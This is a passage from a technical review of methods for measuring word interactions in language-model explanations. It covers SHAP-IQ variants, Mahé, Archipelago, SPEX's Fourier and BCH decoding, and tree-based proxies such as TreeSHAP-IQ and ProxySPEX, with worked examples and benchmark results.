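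KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to fit the single-word scores, subtracts what they explain, fits the pairs to the remainder, and repeats this up to the chosen order. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this gives the Shapley interaction index for pairs. For larger groups, they have a conjecture supported by numerical checks. On the 14-token reviews, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ were the best methods for pairs, and KernelSHAP-IQ was the better of the two for triples. In one review, it attributed most of the positive sentiment to the interaction of "never" and "forget", although "forget" alone had a negative score. A poor estimate at one order makes the estimates at all higher orders worse, because each fit uses the remainder from the previous one.

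A more recent paper, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to these methods. It proposes a competing method, and describes SHAP-IQ as fast but inaccurate and KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate but needing impractically many samples. It also shows why larger groups are much harder for sampling methods like SHAP-IQ. Its bound on the variance of the estimates grows as n^(k−1) for groups of k words in a text of n words, so at 100 words, going from pairs to triples multiplies the bound by 100.

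### Why the limit is about 20 features

SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ all reduce the number of model calls, but each still keeps at least one estimate for every group of the chosen order, even if the group's words don't interact. SVARM-IQ keeps 2ᵏ(n − k + 1) averages per group. In total, that is 4,732 averages for pairs among 14 words, about 2 million for pairs among 100 words, and 127 million for triples among 100. A regression has an unknown for each group, so fitting triples among 100 words without further assumptions takes at least 161,700 model calls.

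Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both put the practical limit for these methods at about 20 features. Some experiments have gone beyond it using artificial functions, whose true interactions the researchers could work out from the function itself. The 2023 SHAP-IQ experiments include a function of 30 features, and the KernelSHAP-IQ experiments include one of 40, which has only 780 pairs. For a language model, the only sure way to get the true values is to run every mask. Beyond about 20 features, an estimate may still be good, but checking it takes a great deal of computation, which helps explain why the language tests used 14 tokens.

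The limit is on the number of features, so any of these methods can handle an article of 20 sentences if each sentence is one feature. *shapiq* (2024) describes an open-source package that makes SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ easy to try at that scale.

### What pairs have shown about language models

Researchers have also used pair interactions to study language models in general, where they can average over many texts and don't need exact scores for any one. Singhvi and colleagues, in their 2024 preprint, took passages of up to 50 tokens from Wikipedia. For each pair of tokens, they measured the model on the intact text, the text without one token, the text without the other, and the text without both, replacing missing tokens with padding. This gives the discrete derivative in a single context, with all other tokens visible, which made 50-token passages feasible. All 1,225 pairs in such a passage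 take 1,276 distinct masks, while the full Shapley index takes 2⁵⁰.

The output was the model's full list of probabilities for the next or missing word, so each interaction was also a list of numbers. Singhvi and colleagues reduced each list to its overall size, divided by the size of the original output. This score measures how strongly two tokens interact, but not whether they reinforce or cancel each other. Because the outputs are probabilities, some of the measured interaction may come from that scale.

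*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), the published version, reports that tokens in idioms interact nonlinearly, both in models that predict the next word and in models like BERT that fill in hidden words. This makes sense, since the meaning of "break a leg" isn't the sum of the meanings of its words. The preprint adds that in BERT, the idiom effect appeared at all distances between the tokens and was strongest when the predicted word was nearby. In GPT-2, it appeared mainly when the tokens were further from each other and from the predicted word. The preprint also reports that pieces of a single word interacted less than average in BERT, perhaps because each piece is easy to guess from the others.

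The idiom result also appears in a 2023 workshop version, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*. Both earlier versions found that interactions followed grammatical distance mainly in BERT-type models, but the abstract of the 2025 version reports this correlation for next-word models. Until someone explains the difference, it is probably too early to claim that either kind of model relies more on grammar.

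An interaction score also might not reveal grammar even if the model uses it. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested this in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*. They trained models to classify strings from artificial grammars until the models made no mistakes, then checked whether interaction methods could recover the known rules. Some methods could, but only under specific configurations. A weak match between interactions and grammar in a real model could therefore be due to either the model or the method.

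### Mahé: finding candidates with a small network

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) presents Mahé, a method that avoids scoring every group. Mahé trains a small neural network to imitate the model around one text, then examines that network's internals to choose which groups to score.

To perturb a text for a sentiment classifier, Mahé hides a random number of words, up to a limit, and records the model's output. Tsang and colleagues fitted the small network to the outputs for 5,000 perturbed versions of each text, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The network has three layers of 50, 30 and 10 units, and a penalty during training pushes unneeded connections towards zero.

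Neural interaction detection finds the groups. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the words and passes it through a nonlinear function. Words can interact only if their signals are combined before such a function, so words with large weights into the same unit are candidates. If one unit has weights of 0.9 for "not", 0.8 for "bad" and 0.02 for every other word, "not, bad" becomes a candidate group. The procedure assumes that each unit captures at most one interaction, and ranks the groups by the strength of their weights. A group can have any number of words, and they don't have to be next to each other.

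Mahé then builds an additive model. It starts with one coefficient per word, as in LIME, and freezes those coefficients. It takes the top-ranked group and trains another small network, which receives only the words in that group, to predict what the coefficients got wrong. Then it adds the next group, and so on. Each addition is a level of the explanation, with a score for the new group and a measure of how well the whole model fits. Mahé stops when further levels improve the fit by less than 10%.

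For the review "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the single-word coefficients reach an R² of 0.62. Adding "not, bad" raises it to 0.75, and "not, bad, bland" to 0.92. A fourth level, "film, not, bad, bland", raises it only to 0.93. A reader can see where making the explanation more complex stops improving the fit much, which an ordinary list of interactions doesn't show.

The levels don't always nest, however. For "a very average science fiction film", Mahé adds "science, fiction", then "a, average", then "a, very, average". The result is a ranked list of groups, some of which contain others, though Tsang and colleagues call it hierarchical.

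### Does Mahé search exhaustively?

Mahé builds its explanations by training one network to find groups of interacting words. The number of checks is roughly the number of words times the number of first-layer units, so 16 words and 50 units need about 800 checks, compared with 65,536 possible subsets. Tsang and colleagues contrast Mahé, their method, with methods that train a separate model for each possible interaction, a number that grows as 2ⁿ for n words. In the paper that introduced HEDGE, Chen and colleagues describe Mahé as an exhaustive search over interactions between any features, and therefore computationally demanding. That description is wrong about how Mahé builds its explanations.

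The confusion may come from two other places where the paper mentions exhaustive search. Tsang and colleagues needed it in their experiments for the rival methods, which score a given group but don't find groups to score. They also list it as a limitation of a separate part of Mahé that tests whether an interaction behaves the same way in every text.

In that separate part, Tsang and colleagues examined an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) trained to classify sentiment. The interaction of "not" and "good" was negative in 96.7% of 213 sentences, and that of "not" and "miss" was positive in 97.7% of 133. The classifier had also learned to treat "too, bad" as a positive interaction, which looks like a mistake. When they retrained the model to reverse an interaction in a single sentence, it almost always reversed in the other sentences too, and test accuracy fell by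 an average of 1.5%. This is good evidence that the groups correspond to something in the classifier and aren't an artefact of the small network.

### How well Mahé works

For the detection tests, Tsang and colleagues trained models on artificial functions of ten features with one known interaction, such as 10x₁x₂ plus the sum of the other features. They compared Mahé with a SHAP method for decision trees and two versions of agglomerative contextual decomposition, which works from a network's internals. Mahé was the only method that could both find the interaction and fit its effect. This was an easy test, with few features and only one interaction to find. Tsang and colleagues also say that the groups are not guaranteed to be correct.

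Tsang and colleagues measured Mahé's fit on real models. For an LSTM classifier, the average squared error on perturbed sentences that Mahé hadn't trained on was 0.101 with single-word coefficients, 0.056 with one group added, and 0.024 with all the groups. In another test, Mahé predicted whether an English–French translation model's output would contain "cet", the form of "this" or "that" that French uses before masculine nouns starting with a vowel sound. The choice depends on "this" and the noun together, as in "this event". Adding one group raised the AUC, the chance of ranking a translation with "cet" above one without it, from 0.75 to 0.94. These averages leave out texts in which Mahé found no interaction, at most a fifth of the total. Most of the participants Tsang and colleagues recruited also preferred explanations that included an interaction.

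Mahé works poorly when there are many features relative to the number of samples, because the small network can then memorise the samples without learning which words work together. In a test on artificial data with 100 features, it needed at least ten samples per feature to recover 5 to 15 pairs reliably. With the same ten samples per feature, its results were unstable at 1,000 features, and it found nothing at 10,000. Tsang and colleagues recommend staying under 100 features.

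There is also little reason to use Mahé on very short texts. A 12-word sentence has 4,096 possible masks, so running the model on all of them takes fewer calls than the 5,000 Mahé made per text, and it gives every interaction exactly. At 16 words, the average length of the reviews in these experiments, exact values would take 13 times as many calls as Mahé.

If the neighbourhood is too wide, meaning that Mahé hides too many words at once, the small network has to imitate the model over a broad range of inputs, and the groups can become too large to be informative. Tsang and colleagues advise adjusting the width for each task.

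### Merging pairs into larger groups

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu published in 2020, finds larger groups by testing every pair of features and merging the detected pairs that overlap. If it detects "not, bad" and "bad, bland", it merges them into "not, bad, bland". Because it tests only pairs, a 100-word text needs 4,950 tests rather than millions.

The result depends heavily on the threshold for accepting a pair. In "never fails to impress", a high threshold accepts only "never, fails". A lower one also accepts "fails, impress", and because both pairs contain "fails", all three words merge into one group. The merged group doesn't show that one pair is several times as strong as the other. In a long text, a chain of weak pairs could join words that have no direct effect on each other.

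## Finding a few strong interactions in long texts

Archipelago still has to test every pair of words, which means 499,500 tests for a 1,000-word text. SPEX can use a well-designed set of masks to find the groups of words that interact strongly, without listing or testing every possible group, if two assumptions hold: only a few groups have much effect on the output (sparsity), and those groups contain few words (low degree).

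### Fourier coefficients

SPEX searches for Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a group S is

F(S) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(T), summed over every set T of kept words.

A group's coefficient is the average of the model's outputs over all masks, with the sign changed for each mask that keeps an odd number of the group's words. Adding up the coefficients of all groups, with signs set by the same rule, gives back the model's output for any mask.

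For "never, fails" in the invented phrase, the masks that keep both words or neither have outputs of 1, 3, 0 and 2, which total 6. The masks that keep exactly one have outputs of −1, 1, −2 and −1, which total −3. The coefficient is (6 + 3)/8 = 1.125.

| Group | Fourier coefficient | Share of the variation in output |
|---|---|---|
| constant (no words) | 0.375 | none |
| never | −0.625 | 15.7% |
| fails | 0.125 | 0.6% |
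| impress | −0.875 | 30.8% |
| never, fails | 1.125 | 50.9% |
| never, impress | 0.125 | 0.6% |
| fails, impress | −0.125 | 0.6% |
| all three | −0.125 | 0.6% |

"Impress" raises the output on average, but its coefficient is negative because the formula subtracts the outputs for inputs that contain the word. Multiplying a coefficient by −2 once for each word in the group gives the Banzhaf interaction index, so the index for "never, fails" is (−2)² × 1.125 = 4.5, as before.

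The last column is each squared coefficient divided by the sum of the squares, excluding the constant. Because the Fourier patterns are uncorrelated, this is the share of the variation that each group accounts for. Keeping only the three largest coefficients and the constant therefore gives an R² of 0.97. The other four groups hardly matter, which is what sparsity means in this small example.

### Why not search for Möbius coefficients?

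Kang (2024) proposed the Möbius algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, but it amplified noise too much to work in practice. Finding K groups of at most t words takes a number of model calls proportional to K·t·log n, even in the version designed to tolerate noise.

A Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, which cancels much of the noise. If every mask of a 20-word text is run, the Banzhaf score for five words, calculated from their Fourier coefficient, has 0.03 times the noise of a single output, compared with 5.7 times for the Möbius coefficient. SPEX runs far fewer masks but benefits from the same averaging. A researcher who prefers Möbius coefficients can calculate them afterwards from the Fourier coefficients SPEX has found.

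### Sorting groups into bins

SPEX gives each word a random label of b bits. It makes 2ᵇ masks, one for each possible string of b bits, and keeps a word if its label and the string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. Applying the Fourier formula to the model's outputs on the 2ᵇ masked texts produces 2ᵇ numbers, called bins. Each bin is the sum of the coefficients of many groups of words. A group's coefficient goes into the bin indexed by the exclusive-or of its words' labels, where each bit is 1 if an odd number of the labels have a 1 in that position.

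Suppose b = 2, "never" has the label 10, and "fails" and "impress" both have 01. The four masks keep nothing, "never", "fails, impress" and all three words, with outputs of 0, −1, −1 and 3. Bin 11 is

(0 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.25.

This bin contains two groups, "never, fails" with a coefficient of 1.125 and "never, impress" with a coefficient of 0.125. These masks always keep or hide "fails" and "impress" together, so they can't show which group is the strong one.

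### Identifying the group in a bin

To find out, SPEX repeats the masks with some words flipped, hiding those that were kept and keeping those that were hidden. A group's coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped words.

| Word flipped | Outputs of the four masks | Bin 11 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, −1, −1, 3 | 1.25 |
| never | −1, 0, 3, −1 | −1.25 |
| fails | −2, 1, 2, 1 | −1 |
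| impress | 2, 1, −2, 1 | 1 |

The sign changes for "never" and "fails" but not for "impress", so the strong group is "never, fails". Restoring the signs of the three flipped readings and averaging them gives 1.08, close to the true 1.125. With three words, this procedure uses all eight masks, so it saves masks only on longer texts.

Flipping one word at a time would take 100 rounds for 100 words. If the group were a single word, seven rounds would be enough. The words are numbered in binary, and each round flips every word that has a 1 in a particular position. If the group is word 37, which is 0100101 in binary, the sign changes only in the three rounds for its 1s, which identifies the word. With larger groups, the words' patterns combine, and two different groups can produce the same combined pattern.

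SPEX gets around this with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. The code specifies which words to flip in each of roughly t·log₂ n rounds, so that every group of up to t words has its own pattern of signs. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds, even with some wrong signs, if the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, the code tolerates two wrong signs for a three-word group but none for a five-word group. Their program therefore also tries changing the least certain signs, whose readings are close to zero, and this recovers some groups that would otherwise be lost.

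Before accepting a group, SPEX checks that its labels really lead to that bin and that its pattern closely matches the readings.

### Separating groups that share a bin

Two strong groups can land in the same bin. If "never" has the label 10, "fails" 01 and "impress" 11, then the groups "never, fails" and "impress" share bin 11. Their coefficients nearly cancel, so the bin contains only 1.125 − 0.875 = 0.25.

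SPEX therefore repeats the procedure with C different sets of random labels. Groups that collide under one set will probably separate under another. Once SPEX has found "never, fails" with the first set, it subtracts that group's estimated coefficient, 1.08, from the bin the group shares with "impress" in the second set. That leaves −0.83, which is close to the coefficient of "impress", so SPEX can now decode "impress" too. It keeps decoding and subtracting in this way, a process called message passing, until no new groups appear.

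### The number of model calls

Each set of labels needs 2ᵇ masks, repeated for about t·log₂ n patterns of flipped words. The total is therefore about

C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂ n.

The published settings are C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For 100 features, this gives 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64, or about 25,500 model calls. The experiments used 31,488 at that length because BCH codes come only in certain sizes. The code that covers 93 to 215 features needs 40 rounds of flipping plus one round without flipping, for a total of 768 × 41 = 31,488 calls. At ten calls a second, that takes 52 minutes. SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the calls can run in parallel.

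Longer texts need only slightly more calls. With b = 8, 1,000 features take 43,008 calls, about a third more than 100 features. The number of bins matters much more, since adding 1 to b doubles the number of calls. With 100 features, b = 4 takes 1,968 calls and b = 6 takes 7,872. For texts of 14 features or fewer, running every possible mask takes fewer calls than SPEX with b = 8.

When the number of features is moderate and the groups are small, Kang and colleagues suggest fitting the Fourier coefficients directly by regression, with a penalty that pushes weak ones to zero. This means listing the groups again, but they found the regression usually predicted the model's output better than Faith-Shap.

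### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. For Sentiment, they explained DistilBERT's classifications of 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words. For HotpotQA and DROP, they explained the answers of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 100 examples from each dataset. Answering DROP's questions about a paragraph requires counting, adding or sorting. For DROP, the features were words.

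The table shows R² on random masks. Faith-Banzhaf is a version of Faith-Shap that gives every mask equal weight, and the table uses the highest order feasible at each length.

| Text | SPEX | Best method with one score per feature | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | too costly |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
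| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | too costly |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too costly |

According to its abstract, SPEX improves on marginal methods by up to 20% on long inputs. The table roughly supports that upper figure, but the gap varies a lot. On DROP, it falls from 0.24 in one length group to 0.04 in the next. On inputs short enough for Faith-Banzhaf, SPEX performs about as well, and its main advantage is that it still runs when inputs are too long to list the groups.

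As with the Banzhaf index, nearly all the masks hide about half the words. An R² of 0.71 on a review of more than 1,000 words is therefore weak evidence of how well the explanation works when only a few words are hidden.

SPEX does less well with few masks. Butler and colleagues, a group that includes most of the SPEX researchers, compared it with LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. They allowed up to 8n·log₂ n masks, which is about 5,300 for 100 features. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only near the top of that range, and on everything except Sentiment it had too few masks to beat LASSO at identifying influential features. The original SPEX paper reports that SPEX often beat linear and pairwise methods even at b = 4. The two papers used different models and text lengths, so both results may be right, but a SPEX run with few masks is hard to recommend without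 checking it against a linear fit. Butler and colleagues designed ProxySPEX to fix this by fitting decision trees to the outputs.

### Do the groups make sense?

HotpotQA's annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer, so the groups a method finds can be checked against human judgement. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest groups for each question and calculated the share of each group's sentences that the annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of masks tested. In one example of 128 sentences, its strongest group of three was the three marked sentences.

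This shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but it isn't good evidence that the model combines them, because a "group" of one marked sentence gets a full score. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) raise a related objection: the annotations are a flat list, while SPEX returns interactions. Yu also co-wrote the SPEX paper. Sanchez and Yu add that researchers still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret, and that the method has been tried on only a handful of datasets.

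The altered trolley problem is a better test because replacing the four words SPEX identified brought GPT-4o mini's failure rate close to zero. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might cause the reader physical strain. Before the replacement, GPT-4o mini wrongly judged "You should not pull the lever" false 92.1% of the time. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", and the interaction among the four words was negative.

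Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly, with 11.8% correct over 1,000 attempts, but for different reasons. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about physical strain, and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing the sentence about strain raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is surprising because the strain is an extra reason not to pull the lever. The improvement supports SPEX's explanation, though most answers were still wrong.

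### Evidence that few interactions matter

The best-known theoretical support comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They prove that a network has relatively few strong interactions under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than some fixed number of features.
- On average, the output rises as more of the input becomes visible.
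- The output doesn't collapse when part of the input is hidden. More precisely, the average output with m′ features visible is at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

The number of strong interactions of a given order then grows roughly as nᵖ, as long as positive and negative interactions don't almost entirely cancel. Ren and colleagues measured p at around 0.9 to 1.5 in three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose ten words from each of 1,000 sentences, giving 1,024 possible groups per sentence, and counted the groups whose interactions were at least 5% as strong as the strongest. The average count per sentence was about 29 to 51, depending on the model. The 10% to 15% of sentences that broke the second condition had more strong interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but these were still fairly sparse.

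More recent models look similar. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 to 150 interactions per input as typical, and its experiments cover Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models.

However, all these counts are for Möbius-type interactions. SPEX needs sparse Fourier coefficients, which a small number of Möbius interactions doesn't guarantee. An effect that appears only when k particular words are all present is one Möbius coefficient, but it spreads over 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients of equal size, which is 8 for three words and 1,024 for ten. The evidence therefore applies to SPEX only if the groups of interacting words are small.

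There is separate evidence that they usually are. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) links the Fourier structure of a function to its average sensitivity, a measure of how often changing one input changes the output. Highly sensitive functions are hard to learn for transformers, the networks behind language models. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers with random starting weights are biased towards low sensitivity, and reports that the bias persists after training. But the same theory predicts that transformers should be unable to learn a function called FIRST, and in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is a poor measure of how simple language models are in practice. Even if the bias is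 real, it favours interactions within small groups of words without limiting the number of groups. A model could have a weak interaction between every pair of words and still have low sensitivity.

### Reasons for doubt

How sparse a model's interactions look depends partly on how they are measured. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that its extraction method gives sparser interactions than plain Möbius coefficients. A small percentage can also be misleading, because it can still mean hundreds of interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, the strongest 3% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs with little error. The example question has 13 words and, by that paper's count, 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% is about 490.

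The SPEX results are mixed evidence for sparsity. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, where SPEX could recover nearly everything, it found an average of 370 non-zero coefficients, or 37% of those possible. On the longest reviews it found only 82, but R² fell to 0.71. The other 29% of the variation may be spread over many weak groups, or belong to groups too large to decode. A short list from SPEX therefore doesn't prove sparsity, since SPEX can only report groups that stand out in their bins. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients matched the faithfulness of their full tree-based explanation on Sentiment. This is encouraging, but the full explanation was itself an approximation.

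Ren and colleagues also describe cases where interactions are dense. One is a task that depends on every input, such as judging whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. In Fourier terms this is a single coefficient, but its group contains the whole input, so SPEX with t = 5 can't decode it. Another is a long list of alternatives, any one of which is enough, such as ten sentences that each give the answer to a question. A random mask leaves at least one of them visible 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the output hardly changes and SPEX would give all ten almost no credit. This matters in practice because prompts assembled from several documents often repeat facts.

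### What dense interactions do to SPEX

With 256 bins and 100 equally strong groups, a given group has a 68% chance of being alone in its bin, and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of three sets of labels. Nearly all the groups can be decoded, and subtracting them isolates the rest so they can be decoded too. With 1,000 strong groups, the chance of being alone under at least one set falls to about 6%. Most bins then contain a mixture whose signs match no single group, so few groups can be decoded and subtracted. SPEX misses strong groups as a result, and some of the groups it reports may be wrong.

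A user can notice this by testing the explanation on new random masks. The clearest warning is an R² that is low or no better than that of a linear regression fitted to the same outputs. A user can also increase b by 1. If R² rises sharply or many new groups appear, there were too few bins. Running SPEX again with new random labels shows which groups appeared only by chance with the first set.

None of these checks shows whether an interaction would stay stable if the prompt changed slightly. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, changes as slight as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" made 60% to 80% of the strong interactions unstable, even when the model's answer stayed the same. An interaction counted as unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In a question about which animal doesn't lay eggs, the interaction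 of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.52 to −0.06. Anyone drawing conclusions about the model from a large group of words should therefore repeat the analysis with a slightly reworded prompt.

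## Computing interactions on tree models and using trees as proxies

SPEX makes tens of thousands of model calls because it relies only on the model's outputs for masked texts. Decision trees are much easier to explain because their layout shows which features can interact, and a short calculation gives the exact interaction scores. To explain a language model, researchers can fit trees to its outputs and compute the interactions from those trees.

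### Why trees give exact scores

A decision tree predicts through a sequence of yes/no questions about features. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. When the features are words that can be kept or masked, each question is whether a particular word is present.

The small tree below covers "never" and "fails" from the invented phrase, with "impress" hidden. The root splits on "never", and both branches then split on "fails".

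| "never" | "fails" | Output at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 |
| present | absent | −1 |
| absent | present | −2 |
| present | present | 1 |

The interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4, as before.

Two words can interact in a tree only if some path from the root to a leaf tests for both. A different tree might test for "fails" only when "never" is present and for "impress" only when "never" is absent. In any context, at most one of "fails" and "impress" could then affect the prediction, so their interaction would be zero. Words that share a path may still not interact. If the last leaf in the table were −3, the two effects would add up.

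Most tree models used in practice add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Each interaction score for the whole model is the sum of the corresponding scores for the individual trees, so an algorithm can process the trees one at a time.

### SHAP interaction values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, introduced SHAP interaction values, which give a score to every pair of features in a tree model. For features i and j, the score Φᵢⱼ is half their Shapley interaction index. The scores go into a square table with a row and a column for each feature, so every pair has two cells, and each cell holds half of the pair's interaction. The diagonal holds the main effects, which are what remains of each feature's SHAP value φᵢ after subtracting its share of the interactions:

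Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

In the small tree, adding "never" first changes the output by −1, and adding it after "fails" changes the output by 3, so its SHAP value is the average, 1. Adding "fails" first changes the output by −2, and adding it after "never" changes the output by 2, so its SHAP value is 0. Subtracting 2 from each SHAP value gives main effects of −1 for "never" and −2 for "fails".

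| | never | fails |
|---|---|---|
| **never** | −1 | 2 |
| **fails** | 2 | −2 |

Each row adds up to its word's SHAP value, and the whole table adds up to 1, the tree's output for both words. The interaction is 4, but it is easy to mistake a single cell, which is 2, for the whole interaction.

For all three words of the phrase, the main effects are the same as the corrected Shapley scores in the comparison of indices.

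An equal split is a convention, but people seem to find it natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a tree in which a fever and a cough together raised a patient's risk score from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. Equal shares were the most common answer.

### How the calculation avoids running every mask

Computing SHAP values directly from their definition requires evaluating the tree on every mask, and the number of masks doubles with each feature. Tree SHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, instead sends all the masks down the tree together. At each branch, it records the proportion of masks of each size that follow it, keeping the sizes separate because the Shapley weights depend on them. One pass gives every feature's SHAP value in time proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in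 a tree and D is the greatest depth.

The algorithm computes the interactions of feature j in two passes, one with j fixed as present and one with j fixed as absent. Φᵢⱼ is half the difference between the two values for feature i. In the small tree, the value of "never" is 3 with "fails" present and −1 with it absent, so Φᵢⱼ is 2. Repeating this for all M features gives a running time of O(TMLD²).

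In their speed test, computing ordinary SHAP values for 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features took 0.08 seconds. At that rate, two passes for each of the 100 features would take about 16 seconds. Sampling would be far slower. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that computing precise interaction values for one medical dataset would have taken more than three years of processor time with methods that treat the model as a black box.

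### Hiding a word in a tree

When a tree splits on a hidden feature, Tree SHAP by default follows both branches and averages their outputs, giving more weight to the branch that more training examples took. Hiding a feature this way is different from masking a word.

Suppose equal numbers of training examples reached the four leaves of the small tree. Hiding both words then gives the average of all four leaves, −0.5. Keeping only "never" gives 0, keeping only "fails" gives −0.5, and keeping both gives 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − (−0.5) + (−0.5) = 1 instead of 4.

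The score of 4 requires treating a hidden word as masked, which always leads to the "absent" branch. This approach is called interventional because it replaces hidden features with specified values. The averaging approach is called path-dependent. Neither is wrong, but only the interventional score matches v(S) as defined for a language model. Thies and colleagues, who compute interactions from trees fitted to another model's outputs, say that path-dependent methods are incompatible with this use. Running Tree SHAP on such trees with its default settings therefore gives scores that don't match v(S).

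### TreeSHAP-IQ: groups of any size

SHAP interaction values cover only pairs of features. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to groups of any size with an algorithm called TreeSHAP-IQ. The algorithm goes through each tree once, maintaining polynomials whose coefficients add up the contributions of all feature sets of a given size, so it never has to list those sets. It can also skip any group until all the group's features have appeared on the current path.

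The running time for groups of s features is proportional to

L · D · C(n − 1, s − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. With 100 features, the last factor is 99 for pairs, 4,851 for triples and nearly 3.8 million for groups of five. The cost no longer depends on the number of masks, but it still grows quickly with the size of the groups.

TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast as the direct calculation on a credit dataset with 20 features, but no faster on a housing dataset with eight. The housing example still shows why pairwise interactions are useful. SHAP gave a house's latitude a positive score, but most of that score came from the interaction between latitude and longitude, which together give the location. In the credit example, Muschalik and colleagues calculated interactions among up to seven features and found almost none that involved six or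 seven.

### The tree is a model, not a parse

These methods are often described as computing interactions "on a given tree". This tree is the prediction model itself, not a parse tree of the sentence. It can split on any words in any order, and its structure doesn't reflect grammar. LS-Tree is the method that starts from a parse.

Tree SHAP and TreeSHAP-IQ can't explain a transformer directly because it doesn't have a tree's leaves and paths. Applying them to a language model requires first fitting a tree model that imitates it. The studies of both methods used tabular data, such as medical records and credit applications.

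### ProxySPEX: fitting trees to a language model

In ProxySPEX, Butler and colleagues use gradient-boosted trees as a proxy for the language model. They keep or mask each feature at random with equal probability, run the language model on the masked inputs, and fit the trees to its outputs. Once the trees are fitted, the method makes no further calls to the language model.

The fitting algorithm builds each tree greedily, picking at each step the question that reduces the error most. In the invented phrase, the average output is 1.25 with "impress" and −0.5 without it, a difference of 1.75. The difference is 1.25 for "never" and only 0.25 in size for "fails". The first question is therefore about "impress". In both branches, the next question is about "never" and the last is about "fails". Although "fails" has almost no effect on average, its effect is large once the tree has separated the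 texts with "never" from those without it. The finished tree reproduces all eight outputs.

One tree can't do this for a review of 400 words. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, so different trees can capture different groups of words. Butler and colleagues tried between 500 and 5,000 trees, with a maximum depth of three, five or no limit, and chose the settings that best predicted masks left out of the fit. A tree's depth limits the size of the groups it can capture, so a tree of depth three can't represent an interaction among four words.

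### Reading Fourier coefficients from a tree

ProxySPEX describes the fitted trees with the same Fourier coefficients as SPEX, but it can calculate them exactly, starting from the leaves. A leaf has only a constant, equal to its output. At each question, the algorithm takes the coefficients of the "absent" and "present" branches and combines them. For every group S,

- the new coefficient of S is half the sum of its coefficients in the two branches;
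- the coefficient of S plus the word in the question is half the difference, absent minus present.

In the small tree, the branch without "never" has leaves 0 and −2, so its constant is −1 and its coefficient for "fails" is 1. The branch with "never" has leaves −1 and 1, so its constant is 0 and its coefficient for "fails" is −1. Combining the two branches at the root gives a constant of −0.5 and coefficients of −0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and (1 − (−1))/2 = 1 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by (−2)² gives the Banzhaf interaction, 4.

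A tree of depth d can have 2ᵈ leaves, and the words on the path to each leaf can form 2ᵈ groups, so the tree can produce up to about 4ᵈ coefficients. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough both for film reviews and for a task that pairs images with captions. ProxySPEX can then refit the coefficients it kept to the original outputs by regression, and it uses the new values if they predict better.

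### Do strong groups contain strong subgroups?

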